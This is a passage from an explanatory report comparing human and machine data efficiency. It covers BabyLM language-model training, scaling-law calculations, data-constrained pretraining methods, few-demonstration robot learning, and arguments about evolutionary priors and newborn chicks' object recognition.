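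**Social exchange.** The 2025 challenge had a track in which a model could learn from a larger "teacher" model. The winner wrote endings to stories, and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) reports that the winner's developers chose the largest permitted teacher because its scores agreed best with their opinions of the stories. The winner scored 54.4 on language tasks, just above the 54.1 of a baseline whose teacher corrected its writing. GPT-BERT scored 63.0 without a teacher. Choshen and colleagues report that no interactive entry beat the models in the Strict track. The teachers had also learned from far more text than any parent, so even a success would not have shown that the whole system could learn from as many words as a child hears.

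Dialogue by itself has done no better. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, models trained on conversations and then rewarded for suitable replies scored at most 56.4% on BLiMP, compared with 72.2% for the baseline. They were better at tracking objects in boxes, scoring up to 36% compared with the baseline's 28%. The simplified language that adults use with children doesn't reliably help either. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared it with Wikipedia text in English, French and German and got inconsistent results, reported in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*.

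Many BabyLM entrants have used curriculum learning to imitate how a child's experience changes over time, usually by starting with easy text and moving to harder text. This was again the most popular approach in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network or its training exercises worked better.

**Active exploration** is the least tested of the proposals. A toddler can point at an object and hear its name, but a standard language model can't choose which sentence it trains on next. AMLM-Hard-Decay comes slightly closer, because its training concentrates on the words the network predicts badly, and this may account for part of its one-point lead. But it still learns from a fixed text and can't seek out new sentences that would resolve its uncertainty. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a system that would switch between learning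 by observation and learning by action, as The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports. They presented a design without a trained model, so it is still unknown whether choosing its own experience would let a machine learn a language from fewer words.

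## Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge limits both the amount of text and the number of times a model may read it. Other researchers fix only the amount of text and increase the computation, to find out how far computation can replace text. This matters in practice because, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows about 3%.

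### What a larger model can save

Most work on this question starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, together with the model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average surprisal per token on text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training text. Researchers find A, B, E and the exponents a and b by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

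Patel uses this law in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that larger models can't close the gap with people. He writes that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data a model needs to reach the same loss by only about a factor of ten.

His figure is easy to check. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The extra parameters shrink the size term by about a% of its value, and the lost data raises the data term by about b% of its value. The best split of the computation is where the two changes cancel out:

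a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At this point the size term is b/a times the data term, so the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to replace it without changing the loss. It grows by a factor of 1 + b/a if the amount of data falls by a factor of:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

DeepMind's published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give a saving of about 8.5 times. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), using 240 runs they reconstructed from the colours of points in one of DeepMind's charts. Their exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658 give a saving of about 7.1 times. Moving either exponent by two standard errors keeps the result between about 6 and 9, so Patel's "about ten" slightly overstates the saving from large models.

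Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each, or 1.4 trillion. With the re-estimated constants, its predicted loss is:

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

An infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens. That is still hundreds of times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered.

Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true of the two published sets of constants, but not in general. If both exponents were 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000.

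### How far to trust the formula

Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants because DeepMind's fitted the runs poorly. DeepMind's software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, and the paper had also rounded them. The original constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, in line with DeepMind's two other methods. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that such fitting choices can lead to quite different conclusions. Chinchilla's advice on how to divide computation has nevertheless held up, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

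Applying the formula to an infinitely large model requires extrapolating much further than that advice does. DeepMind's runs used models of 70 million to about 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula also adds the size and data terms separately, so halving the data should raise the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that a shortage of data cost the larger models more. They proposed a law that links the two terms:

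L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

Here U is the number of different tokens in the training text, and r controls how sharply the model passes from being limited by its size to being limited by its data. When Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss at 400 million, their law's typical error was about a fifth of the Chinchilla form's. The law in *Skaling* (2026) also links size and data, and it too mostly extrapolates better than the Chinchilla form. If scarce data does hurt large models more, unlimited size would probably save less than the factor of seven or eight calculated above.

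However, the Chinchilla constants describe a single training recipe, in which the model reads its text only once. Patel's calculation is therefore good evidence that enlarging such a model won't bring it close to human efficiency, but it can't show what a different recipe would achieve.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest change is to repeat the data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. One with 8.7 billion parameters, trained four times over on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Repetition cut the text needed to a quarter with almost no loss of quality, but it saved no computation, because both models processed the same number of tokens.

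Further passes (called epochs) are worth less. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the decline by replacing D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values.

| Times the model reads the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
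|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The last rows are too optimistic. In this formula, repeating text never raises the loss, but in the experiments the loss eventually rose because the models overfitted, meaning they memorised details of their training text that don't help with new text. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's group left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

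Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly instead of relying on a fitted formula. For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss, then divided the gain by the number of repeated tokens. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to half after about four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those trained on 300. Muennighoff's formula puts this point at about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong's figures are more reliable for small models because they were measured directly, but their main comparison covers only models of up to 361 million parameters.

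They also found that the best number of epochs depends on the size of the model. With a billion different tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A larger model can memorise more on each pass, so it overfits sooner. Repeating one part of the text several times before moving on to the next gave a higher loss than going through the whole text each time.

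With 500 million different tokens, the lowest loss in Chai and Xiong's fit comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained on the text about five times. Any further computation makes the model worse. But they used one training recipe throughout, and other experiments suggest that the limit comes from the recipe.

### Preventing memorisation and averaging models

Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With the standard recipe, they too found that a model could have too many parameters or epochs. They then adjusted weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

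w ← w − ηg − ηλw

Here g is the adjustment that would reduce the training error, η is the step size, and λ sets the strength of the decay. Training keeps restoring weights that help throughout the text, while those that help on only a few passages fade. The standard value of λ is 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that the best value for the largest models was about 30 times higher. With a step size of 0.001, that shrinks the weights by about 0.3% at each step instead of 0.01%.

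With strong decay, larger models kept getting better, up to 1.4 billion parameters. That is 140 times the size that Chinchilla's ratio recommends for 200 million tokens. The loss closely followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 3.43. The best loss with the standard recipe was 3.75.

The second change was to train several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of passages, and to average the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two models give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their losses are 0.11 and 0.92, or 0.51 on average. The combined probability is √(0.9 × 0.4) / [√(0.9 × 0.4) + √(0.1 × 0.6)], or about 0.71, which gives a loss of 0.34. Averaging helps because the models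 make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues got the best results from large groups when each model overfitted somewhat more than is ideal for a model used alone.

They measured the data saving by asking how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | Trained model |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
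| Five averaged models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times | Trained models |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolated twice |

The standard recipe in this comparison already repeats its text and uses the best model size, so these savings come on top of those from repetition. If repetition alone cuts the text needed about fourfold, the five averaged models would need roughly 15 times less text than a model trained on its text only once. This estimate is rough because it combines results from models of different sizes.

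The savings also held at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest they would persist with more data. But the leading models of 2026 train on tens of trillions of tokens, about 10,000 times the largest amount in the experiment.

A much larger figure in the same paper, 17.5 times, comes from a different experiment. Kim and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had pretrained and trained it further on mathematical text. Eight averaged models that used 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. However, the model trained on 73 billion tokens used another group's training settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a well-tuned model might have gained much more from the 73 billion.

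### Hidden words, diffusion and synthetic text

For a time, diffusion language models seemed to make better use of scarce text than ordinary models, which predict the next token. Like Simple Diffusion in the BabyLM Challenge, they learn by restoring hidden tokens, and each pass through the text hides different ones. In 2025, two groups reported that diffusion models overtook ordinary ones when both were trained on a limited text for many passes.

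Xu and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the comparison with strong weight decay. The losses below are for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Most of the diffusion model's advantage had come from poor tuning of the model it was compared with. The last two figures don't show that the diffusion model is worse, because its loss can be calculated only as an upper bound. There is little evidence at this scale that diffusion itself reduces the amount of data a model needs.

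Hiding words seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token on each passage twice, once intact and once with some of its tokens hidden. They estimate that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The loss fell in every matched run on web text, but the evidence from practical tests is weaker. The most striking gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%, though guessing would give 50%.

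Another way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on additional text generated by a model. Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, used it to generate new text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The second model did much better than the first and matched the estimated limit for strong weight decay alone, a data saving of about 2.3 times. The generated text can't contain facts that the first model hadn't already learned, so the gain must come from making better use of the original. One theory is that the second model in effect averages what the first model learned from the text with what it learns itself.

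The same technique can reduce the computation needed to use averaging. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by a group of eight models. It kept 83% of the group's advantage and took an eighth of the computation to run.

Researchers also have models paraphrase existing documents. Xu and colleagues cite 2026 work in which the loss on web text fell as the number of paraphrased versions grew. The data saving is harder to interpret if the paraphrasing model was trained on far more text, because its versions can then add knowledge that the original documents lack. The saving from adding computer code to the training text is also harder to interpret, because the code is itself more data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code could double the effective amount of data for tasks in ordinary language.

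### An open competition and two companies

In February 2026 the research group Q Labs started a competition to train the best language model on 100 million tokens of web text. Anyone can submit a training program, and the one whose model has the lowest loss on unseen text wins (Q Labs, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026). One of the three divisions allows 15 minutes of training on eight data-centre graphics chips, another allows an hour, and the third has almost no limit.

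The starting model had 2.7 billion parameters, used strong weight decay and reached a loss of 3.402. In the unlimited division, averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264, and changes to the network lowered it to 3.185. By 7 March, training for longer and having each new model learn partly from the previous one had lowered it to 3.126. The record in the one-hour division was then 3.295, so about two-fifths of the improvement was possible with little extra computation.

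Later that month Q Labs claimed a tenfold data saving. Its averaged models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had reached a level of performance that it said would normally take a standard model a billion tokens. The tenfold figure is the group's own and depends on the choice of standard model. Comparing the same system with a model that reads its text only once would give a larger saving than Kim and colleagues' comparison. The claim is still plausible, because the competition builds on Kim and colleagues' methods and the training programs are public.

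Investors have also backed companies that want to go much further. Flapping Airplanes aims to build models that learn without huge datasets, and Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) reports that the company raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that almost all neural networks use. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, also wants to reduce the need for training data. Investors' interest isn't evidence that either company has a solution.

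### Saving data and saving computation

All the methods above use extra computation to reduce the amount of text needed, and the increase can be very large. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss by using about 7,000 times as much computation as the Chinchilla law recommends for a single pass over that text.

Published rates of progress in training methods mostly measure how much less computation, rather than how much less data, a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a developer can halve the computation by halving either one, but only halving D saves data. Software that runs the same operations faster lowers the cost of training but changes neither N nor D.

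A method can save computation by using more data. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with about the same amount of computation, because it had a quarter as many parameters and trained on four times as much text. This counts as a major advance in the efficient use of computation, but not of data. Kim and colleagues note that some models now train on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. The growth in training data is therefore partly a commercial choice, and doesn't show that models have become worse at learning from text.

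Contests to train a model as fast as possible reward savings in both data and computing time. Q Labs acknowledges that these contests have improved data efficiency, since a model that needs less text also finishes training sooner. But the contests exclude slow methods such as averaging many models, which have given some of the largest data savings.

Data efficiency has clearly improved in small experiments. Strong weight decay and averaging reach the same loss as a well-tuned standard recipe while using about a quarter as much text from the same source. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that the leading commercial models have made much progress in data efficiency, and credits their improvement mainly to more and better data. His evidence is that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that rivals can copy data, but not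 training methods, by questioning a model through its public interface.

This evidence is indirect. Rivals can also catch up by reading published methods or developing their own, and companies rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether gains came from better text or better learning. A company could settle the question by training models with its 2020 and 2026 methods on the same text, in several amounts up to trillions of tokens, and comparing how much text each method needs to reach the same loss. No company appears to have published such a test.

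## Physical skills learned from a few demonstrations

Language models can train on existing text, but someone usually has to record the movements a robot learns from. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records camera images and movements many times a second. Researchers then fit a policy to these recordings, which is a function that maps camera images to the robot's next movement. Because the policy copies the demonstrator, it doesn't need the trial and error that an Atari agent uses to discover what works.

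### Why copying can take so many demonstrations

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded moment as a labelled example. Training adjusts the policy π to reduce:

Σ |π(o_i) − a_i|²

Here o_i is what the robot observed at moment i, and a_i is the movement the demonstrator made. This formula works badly when a task has several good solutions. If half the demonstrations pass to the left of a cup and half to the right, the prediction with the lowest average error goes straight into the cup. Some newer policies instead use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random numbers into one of the demonstrated movements, as a diffusion model turns noise into a picture.

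A second difficulty is that the policy's movements determine what it sees next. *DexRoam* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error puts the robot in a position unlike those in its training data. The next movement is worse, and the errors grow until the robot can't recover. Skilled demonstrators rarely get into such positions, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of them.

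This affects how much data is needed. If any mistake ruins the attempt, and the chance of a mistake at each decision is p, a policy completes a task of T decisions with probability (1 − p)^T.

| Decisions in the task | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

At ten decisions a second, the rows represent tasks lasting 10 and 100 seconds. To succeed 90% of the time on the longer task, the policy must make a tenth as many mistakes per decision as it could on the shorter one. If its error rate falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations, like learner A's in the first section, it needs 100 times as many demonstrations. Real policies can correct some mistakes, and many plan several movements at once, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

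*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reports how many demonstrations earlier systems used. Google's RT-1 used about 130,000 for 744 tasks, or 175 per task, and two other systems used roughly 200 to 260 per task. Work from another project suggests that complex tasks with two arms may need about 8,000 each. Most of these figures, like the counts of AlphaGo's games, are the amounts used, and fewer might have been enough.

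### One demonstration for each of a thousand tasks

A robot can keep errors from building up by replaying a recorded movement instead of choosing a new one at every moment. Johns (2021), in *Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning*, used this method to teach a robot eight everyday tasks from one human demonstration each. The robot estimated where its hand should be when it started to handle the object, moved there, and repeated the demonstrator's motion. It learned to make that estimate from additional training images, which it had collected by automatically moving its camera around the object.

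Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, added a search for the most suitable stored demonstration, so that the robot could also handle new objects. Dreczkowski and colleagues, from the same laboratory, extended this approach to 1,000 tasks. Their system, MT3, works in three steps:

1. It finds the stored demonstrations of the requested skill and picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object on the table.
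2. It estimates how the new object's position and orientation differ from those in the demonstration, then shifts and rotates the recorded starting position of the hand to match.
3. It moves the hand there and replays the recorded motion without looking again.

One robot recorded all 1,000 demonstrations in 17 hours, or about one a minute. MT3 succeeded 78.25% of the time when it tried each task twice. It succeeded 68% of the time on 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstrations for. The trials included distracting objects and varied lighting, so the results are good evidence that one demonstration can be enough for many simple actions.

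The 1,000 tasks cover only 534 actions with 402 objects, because Dreczkowski and colleagues count the same action on a different object as a new task. Each task is a single interaction by one arm, such as grasping a mug or wiping a surface. MT3 also relies on existing networks to find the object in the image and follow it through the recording, and the 17 hours don't include the data used to train those networks.

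MT3 can't correct a movement once it has started. It often failed at tasks that require millimetre precision, such as inserting plugs or hanging small keys, and it sometimes approached a kettle from the wrong side because it didn't account for the spout. It also can't combine two demonstrations to produce an intermediate movement.

In a smaller experiment with up to 50 demonstrations per task, MT3 did better with three than behavioural cloning did with 50. But behavioural cloning improved quickly between 10 and 50 demonstrations, while the methods that split a task into approach and interaction levelled off, and the researchers expect behavioural cloning to overtake them eventually. MT3's advantage is therefore clearest when demonstrations are very scarce. Behavioural cloning also benefited from a wider variety of tasks, doing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as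 with 600 spread over 12.

A person can demonstrate a task without using a robot. In *DITTO*, Heppert, Argus and colleagues (2024) extract an object's motion from one video of a person, adapt it to the new scene and have a robot carry it out. They tested ten kinds of task. Their system also uses separate models to identify objects, estimate their positions and choose a grip.

### Half an hour of human video

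*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy on video recorded by a person wearing camera glasses, with no robot demonstrations. In a task called Serve Bread, the robot picks up a croissant and puts it on a plate. About 7 minutes of video gave 50% success over 40 trials, and 30 minutes gave 95%. Each demonstration lasts 30 to 40 seconds, so 7 minutes is about 10 to 14 demonstrations and 30 minutes is about 45 to 60.

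Software first replaces the demonstrator's arm in the video with a virtual gripper. It also calculates the position and orientation of each hand and object, and where the hands are relative to each object. The policy learns from both the edited video and these measurements. During training, it also learns to predict how the scene will change, much as EfficientZero predicts its own future states. With 8 minutes of video, these extra predictions raised success from 37.5% to 57.5%, but with 18 minutes or more they made no difference.

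The researchers removed parts of the input to see which mattered, using a task in which two robot arms water a flower pot from a tap.

| Input to the policy, from 30 minutes of data | Success |
|---|---|
| Unedited human video | 7.5% |
| Video of the robot doing the task | 32.5% |
| Positions and orientations, no pictures | 75% |
| Unedited human video plus positions and orientations | 85% |
| Full system | 95% |

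HumanEgo can learn from so little video mainly because other software already locates the objects and hands. Wang and colleagues describe the system as free of large-scale pretraining, but the tools that find, outline and track the objects are pretrained networks, and the glasses come with their own hand tracking. The half hour includes only the new data a person must record for a task.

Each policy also learned only one task, and precision levelled off at about a centimetre. The method assumes that an object doesn't slip or turn in the gripper. But success stayed between 85% and about 91% when the researchers changed the background, lighting, camera angle or objects, so the policies hadn't merely memorised one scene.

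### When human demonstrations aren't enough

DexRoam uses human demonstrations to train a more complicated robot with wheels, a moving torso, two arms and two hands with fingers. Its policy outputs 56 numbers at each step. The researchers started from two large pretrained policies, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Such policies build on networks already trained on pictures and text.

In DexRoam, GR00T trained on 25 robot demonstrations and 50 human ones did at least as well on all three tasks tested as it did with 50 robot demonstrations alone. With π0.5, the mixed set came within five percentage points, or one trial in 20, of the robot-only set. The mixed set used half as many robot demonstrations but raised the total from 50 to 75. Robot-only training was also a low standard to match, with success rates of 29% for GR00T and 32% for π0.5 across all five tasks in the main experiment.

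Without robot demonstrations, DexRoam never succeeded, while HumanEgo had a 95% success rate on Serve Bread. HumanEgo probably did better because it controls simpler two-finger grippers and converts both pictures and movements into a form that people and robots share. DexRoam has to coordinate many more joints, and even with robot data its fingers sometimes touched an object without gripping it firmly enough. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hands cannot sense force or touch.

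*UMI-Bridge* (2026) reports a compromise in which people demonstrate tasks with a handheld gripper that carries a camera. The resulting policies succeeded in 85% and 90% of trials on two tasks for which they had no robot demonstrations. On two other tasks, policies trained on handheld data and a quarter of the robot demonstrations reached 77.5% success, compared with 62.5% for policies trained on all the robot demonstrations alone.

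However, each task had 4,000 handheld demonstrations, about 16 or 17 hours' worth. The system had also learned from 108 hours of video of people using their hands, and it started from the π0.5 policy. These results show that recordings that are easier to make can replace scarce robot recordings, but not that the robot learns a task from little data.

### Fifty demonstrations after four thousand others

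Training on related tasks can also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a new one. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of robots working beside people and trained π0.5 on up to 100 demonstrations from each of 41 tasks. They then compared this version with the original on tasks outside that set. On Waste Sorting, the version with extra training did as well after 50 demonstrations as the original did after 200. On Shelf Cleaning, it reached 60% success with 100 demonstrations, while the original never exceeded 45%, even with 200.

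In Waste Sorting, the robot puts cans in a basket while avoiding a person who is sorting other rubbish. The objects started in nearly the same places each time. Each result comes from 20 trials, so 45% and 60% correspond to nine and twelve successes. The fourfold saving is promising, but it's a rough estimate for one task.

The extra training used at most 4,100 demonstrations, or about 64 hours at the dataset's average length. If it saves 150 demonstrations on each new task, it will have saved as many as it used after about 27 tasks. A company that expects to teach robots hundreds of similar tasks would benefit, but someone who needs only one task would do better to record the 200 demonstrations.

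More demonstrations also don't help if they leave out the right behaviour. In an early version of Waste Sorting, the operators stopped the robot's arms when someone approached, and the trained policy often hit the person. After Song and colleagues told the operators to pull the arms back instead, the policy learned to avoid collisions.

### Operating a robot and driving a car

None of these experiments measured how many demonstrations a person would need. An adult presumably needs none to move a croissant to a plate. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel instead compares how long people and machines take to learn to control unfamiliar equipment. He says, for example, that a person can learn within hours to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid remotely.

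In DexRoam, a remote operator wears a headset and sensor gloves, and software converts their movements into the robot's. The operator already knows how to recognise a cup, plan a route to it and grip it, and mainly has to learn how the robot responds. A robot working unaided also has to decide what to do from its camera images, so the two are learning different tasks.

A closer comparison would be with a trained policy that is moved to a new robot. HumanEgo's policies ran on three makes of arm without new demonstrations, once the researchers had measured the camera's position relative to each arm. All the arms had simple two-finger grippers, so this is a much narrower ability than a person's. But it shows that adjusting to a new arm needn't require much data once a policy has learned the task.

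Patel's example is better evidence that existing robots could do more with better control software, because a robot must be physically capable of any job a person can make it do. The equipment still slows people down, though. In the HumanEgo experiments, a demonstration took 60 to 70 seconds by remote control and 30 to 40 seconds by hand.

Patel's second example is that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's roughly 16 years of earlier physical experience, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours, so his estimate implies at least 93 million to 930 million hours of data, or roughly 3 to 28 billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Those hours are about 5 million to 50 million times the 20 hours of practice alone.

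Patel gives no source for his estimate of the companies' data. A published total of miles driven wouldn't be enough to check it, because developers may train on only a small part of what their cars record and may add simulated driving. The total also wouldn't show how much data the systems needed to reach a learner's standard.

A driverless car has to meet a higher standard than a learner with 20 hours of practice, because it must handle rare dangers alone, while the learner usually has an experienced driver in the next seat. Learner B in the first section, whose error rate falls with the fourth root of the amount of data, needs about 4,000 times as much data to cut its errors to an eighth. If driving systems improve at a similar rate, this higher standard could explain much of the gap Patel describes.

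## Explanations of the human advantage, compared across the cases

Different standards may explain part of the driving gap, but they can't explain Lee and DiCarlo's result, because people and networks faced the same two-way choice between unfamiliar shapes. People learned faster from the first few pictures, so they must have started with something the networks lacked or learned in a different way.

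### What a genome can hold

One explanation is that evolution served as pretraining for people. On this view, we should compare a child's experience with the data a pretrained model needs to learn a new task, not with the trillions of tokens used to pretrain it.

Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to store what a trained model stores. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. He estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 10,000 gigabytes, about 13,000 times the size of the genome. The genome also can't contain a list of the brain's connection strengths, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome.

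Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, accepts this limit but still gives evolution most of the credit. He argues that the genome holds compressed rules for wiring a brain, and that these rules, more than any clever learning algorithm, produce most animal behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice dig the burrows typical of their species even when raised by mothers of another. Often the rules supply a framework that experience fills in. Young rats, for example, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they are.

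*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. Evolution adjusts the genome in the outer loop, and the animal learns in the inner one. Because the genome is small, evolution has to find simple, reusable circuits, which also adapt better to changes in the environment.

A small prior can save a lot of data. In the first section's example, cutting 1,024 possible explanations to four takes eight bits of information. Those eight bits save eight observations for a learner that gets one bit from each, but 800 for a learner that gets a hundredth of a bit. So although the genome's size limits how many facts it can store, it is a poor guide to how much data the genome can save.

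Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, while the learning happens within a lifetime. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist he interviewed, thinks the objectives mattered more. For people, these may include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* offers some supporting evidence from Atari games. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that ordinary agents learn almost nothing. Agents with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar situations eventually beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common benchmark. This is evidence that the right drives can make a task learnable, but it doesn't show that they make learning quick.

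Evolution most plausibly explains the human advantage in seeing and moving, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years. It can't have prepared people specifically for Omniglot's alphabets, Go or Atari, so any help it gives with those must come from general abilities. Its role in language learning is less clear. Zador suggests that innate circuits may help children learn language faster, but BabyLM models learn much of English grammar from 100 million words without any circuits that evolved for language.

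### Chicks and networks raised in the same room

An experimenter who wants to separate what evolution supplies from what experience supplies has to control everything the learner has ever seen. Nobody can do this with children, but it is possible with chicks, which can walk and feed themselves from their first day. In 2013 Justin Wood of Indiana University published an experiment with 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a white box with two screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape on one of the screens, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it and staying near it.

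In the second week, Wood showed each chick its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. The chick's object appeared from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. The chicks recognised their own object from all 11 new ranges, even though on most trials the unfamiliar object was more similar to the original view, pixel by pixel.

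Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the box and moved a camera through it to collect up to 80,000 images. They then trained networks on these images from random settings, without labels. Some of the networks learned from the order of the images, using a method from Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* The method reduces this loss:

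loss = −log [(exp(s_1/τ) + exp(s_2/τ)) / Σ exp(s_k/τ)]

Here s_1 and s_2 are a frame's similarities to the next two frames, the sum covers its similarities to the other frames in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. This resembles the loss used to train CLIP, but the next frames replace the caption. Training brings together the embeddings of views within about 0.3 seconds of each other, so as an object turns, the network learns similar embeddings for the object's different sides.

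The table shows how often some of the networks identified the object from new viewpoints. Guessing would give 50%.

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from the order of images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from separate images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from separate images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The best networks did as well as the chicks or better, and those that learned from the order of images tended to do poorly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. The largest network scored 76.1% without training because of its convolutional structure. Evolution could give an animal a similar head start through the brain's architecture, without storing any facts about objects. But the smallest network started close to chance and still learned the task, as did transformers, which have no built-in assumptions about space. In 2013 Wood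 concluded that newborn brains already contain the machinery for recognising objects. He and his colleagues now think that a general ability to learn from successive views is enough.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues also estimate how much the chicks saw. If a brain learns from ten images a second and a chick sleeps half the time, it receives about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The networks trained on at most 80,000 images, and the best one stopped improving at about 20,000. However, the transformers in the 2023 paper went through their 80,000 images 100 times, or 8 million presentations, so they needed fewer different images than a chick sees in a week but more presentations.

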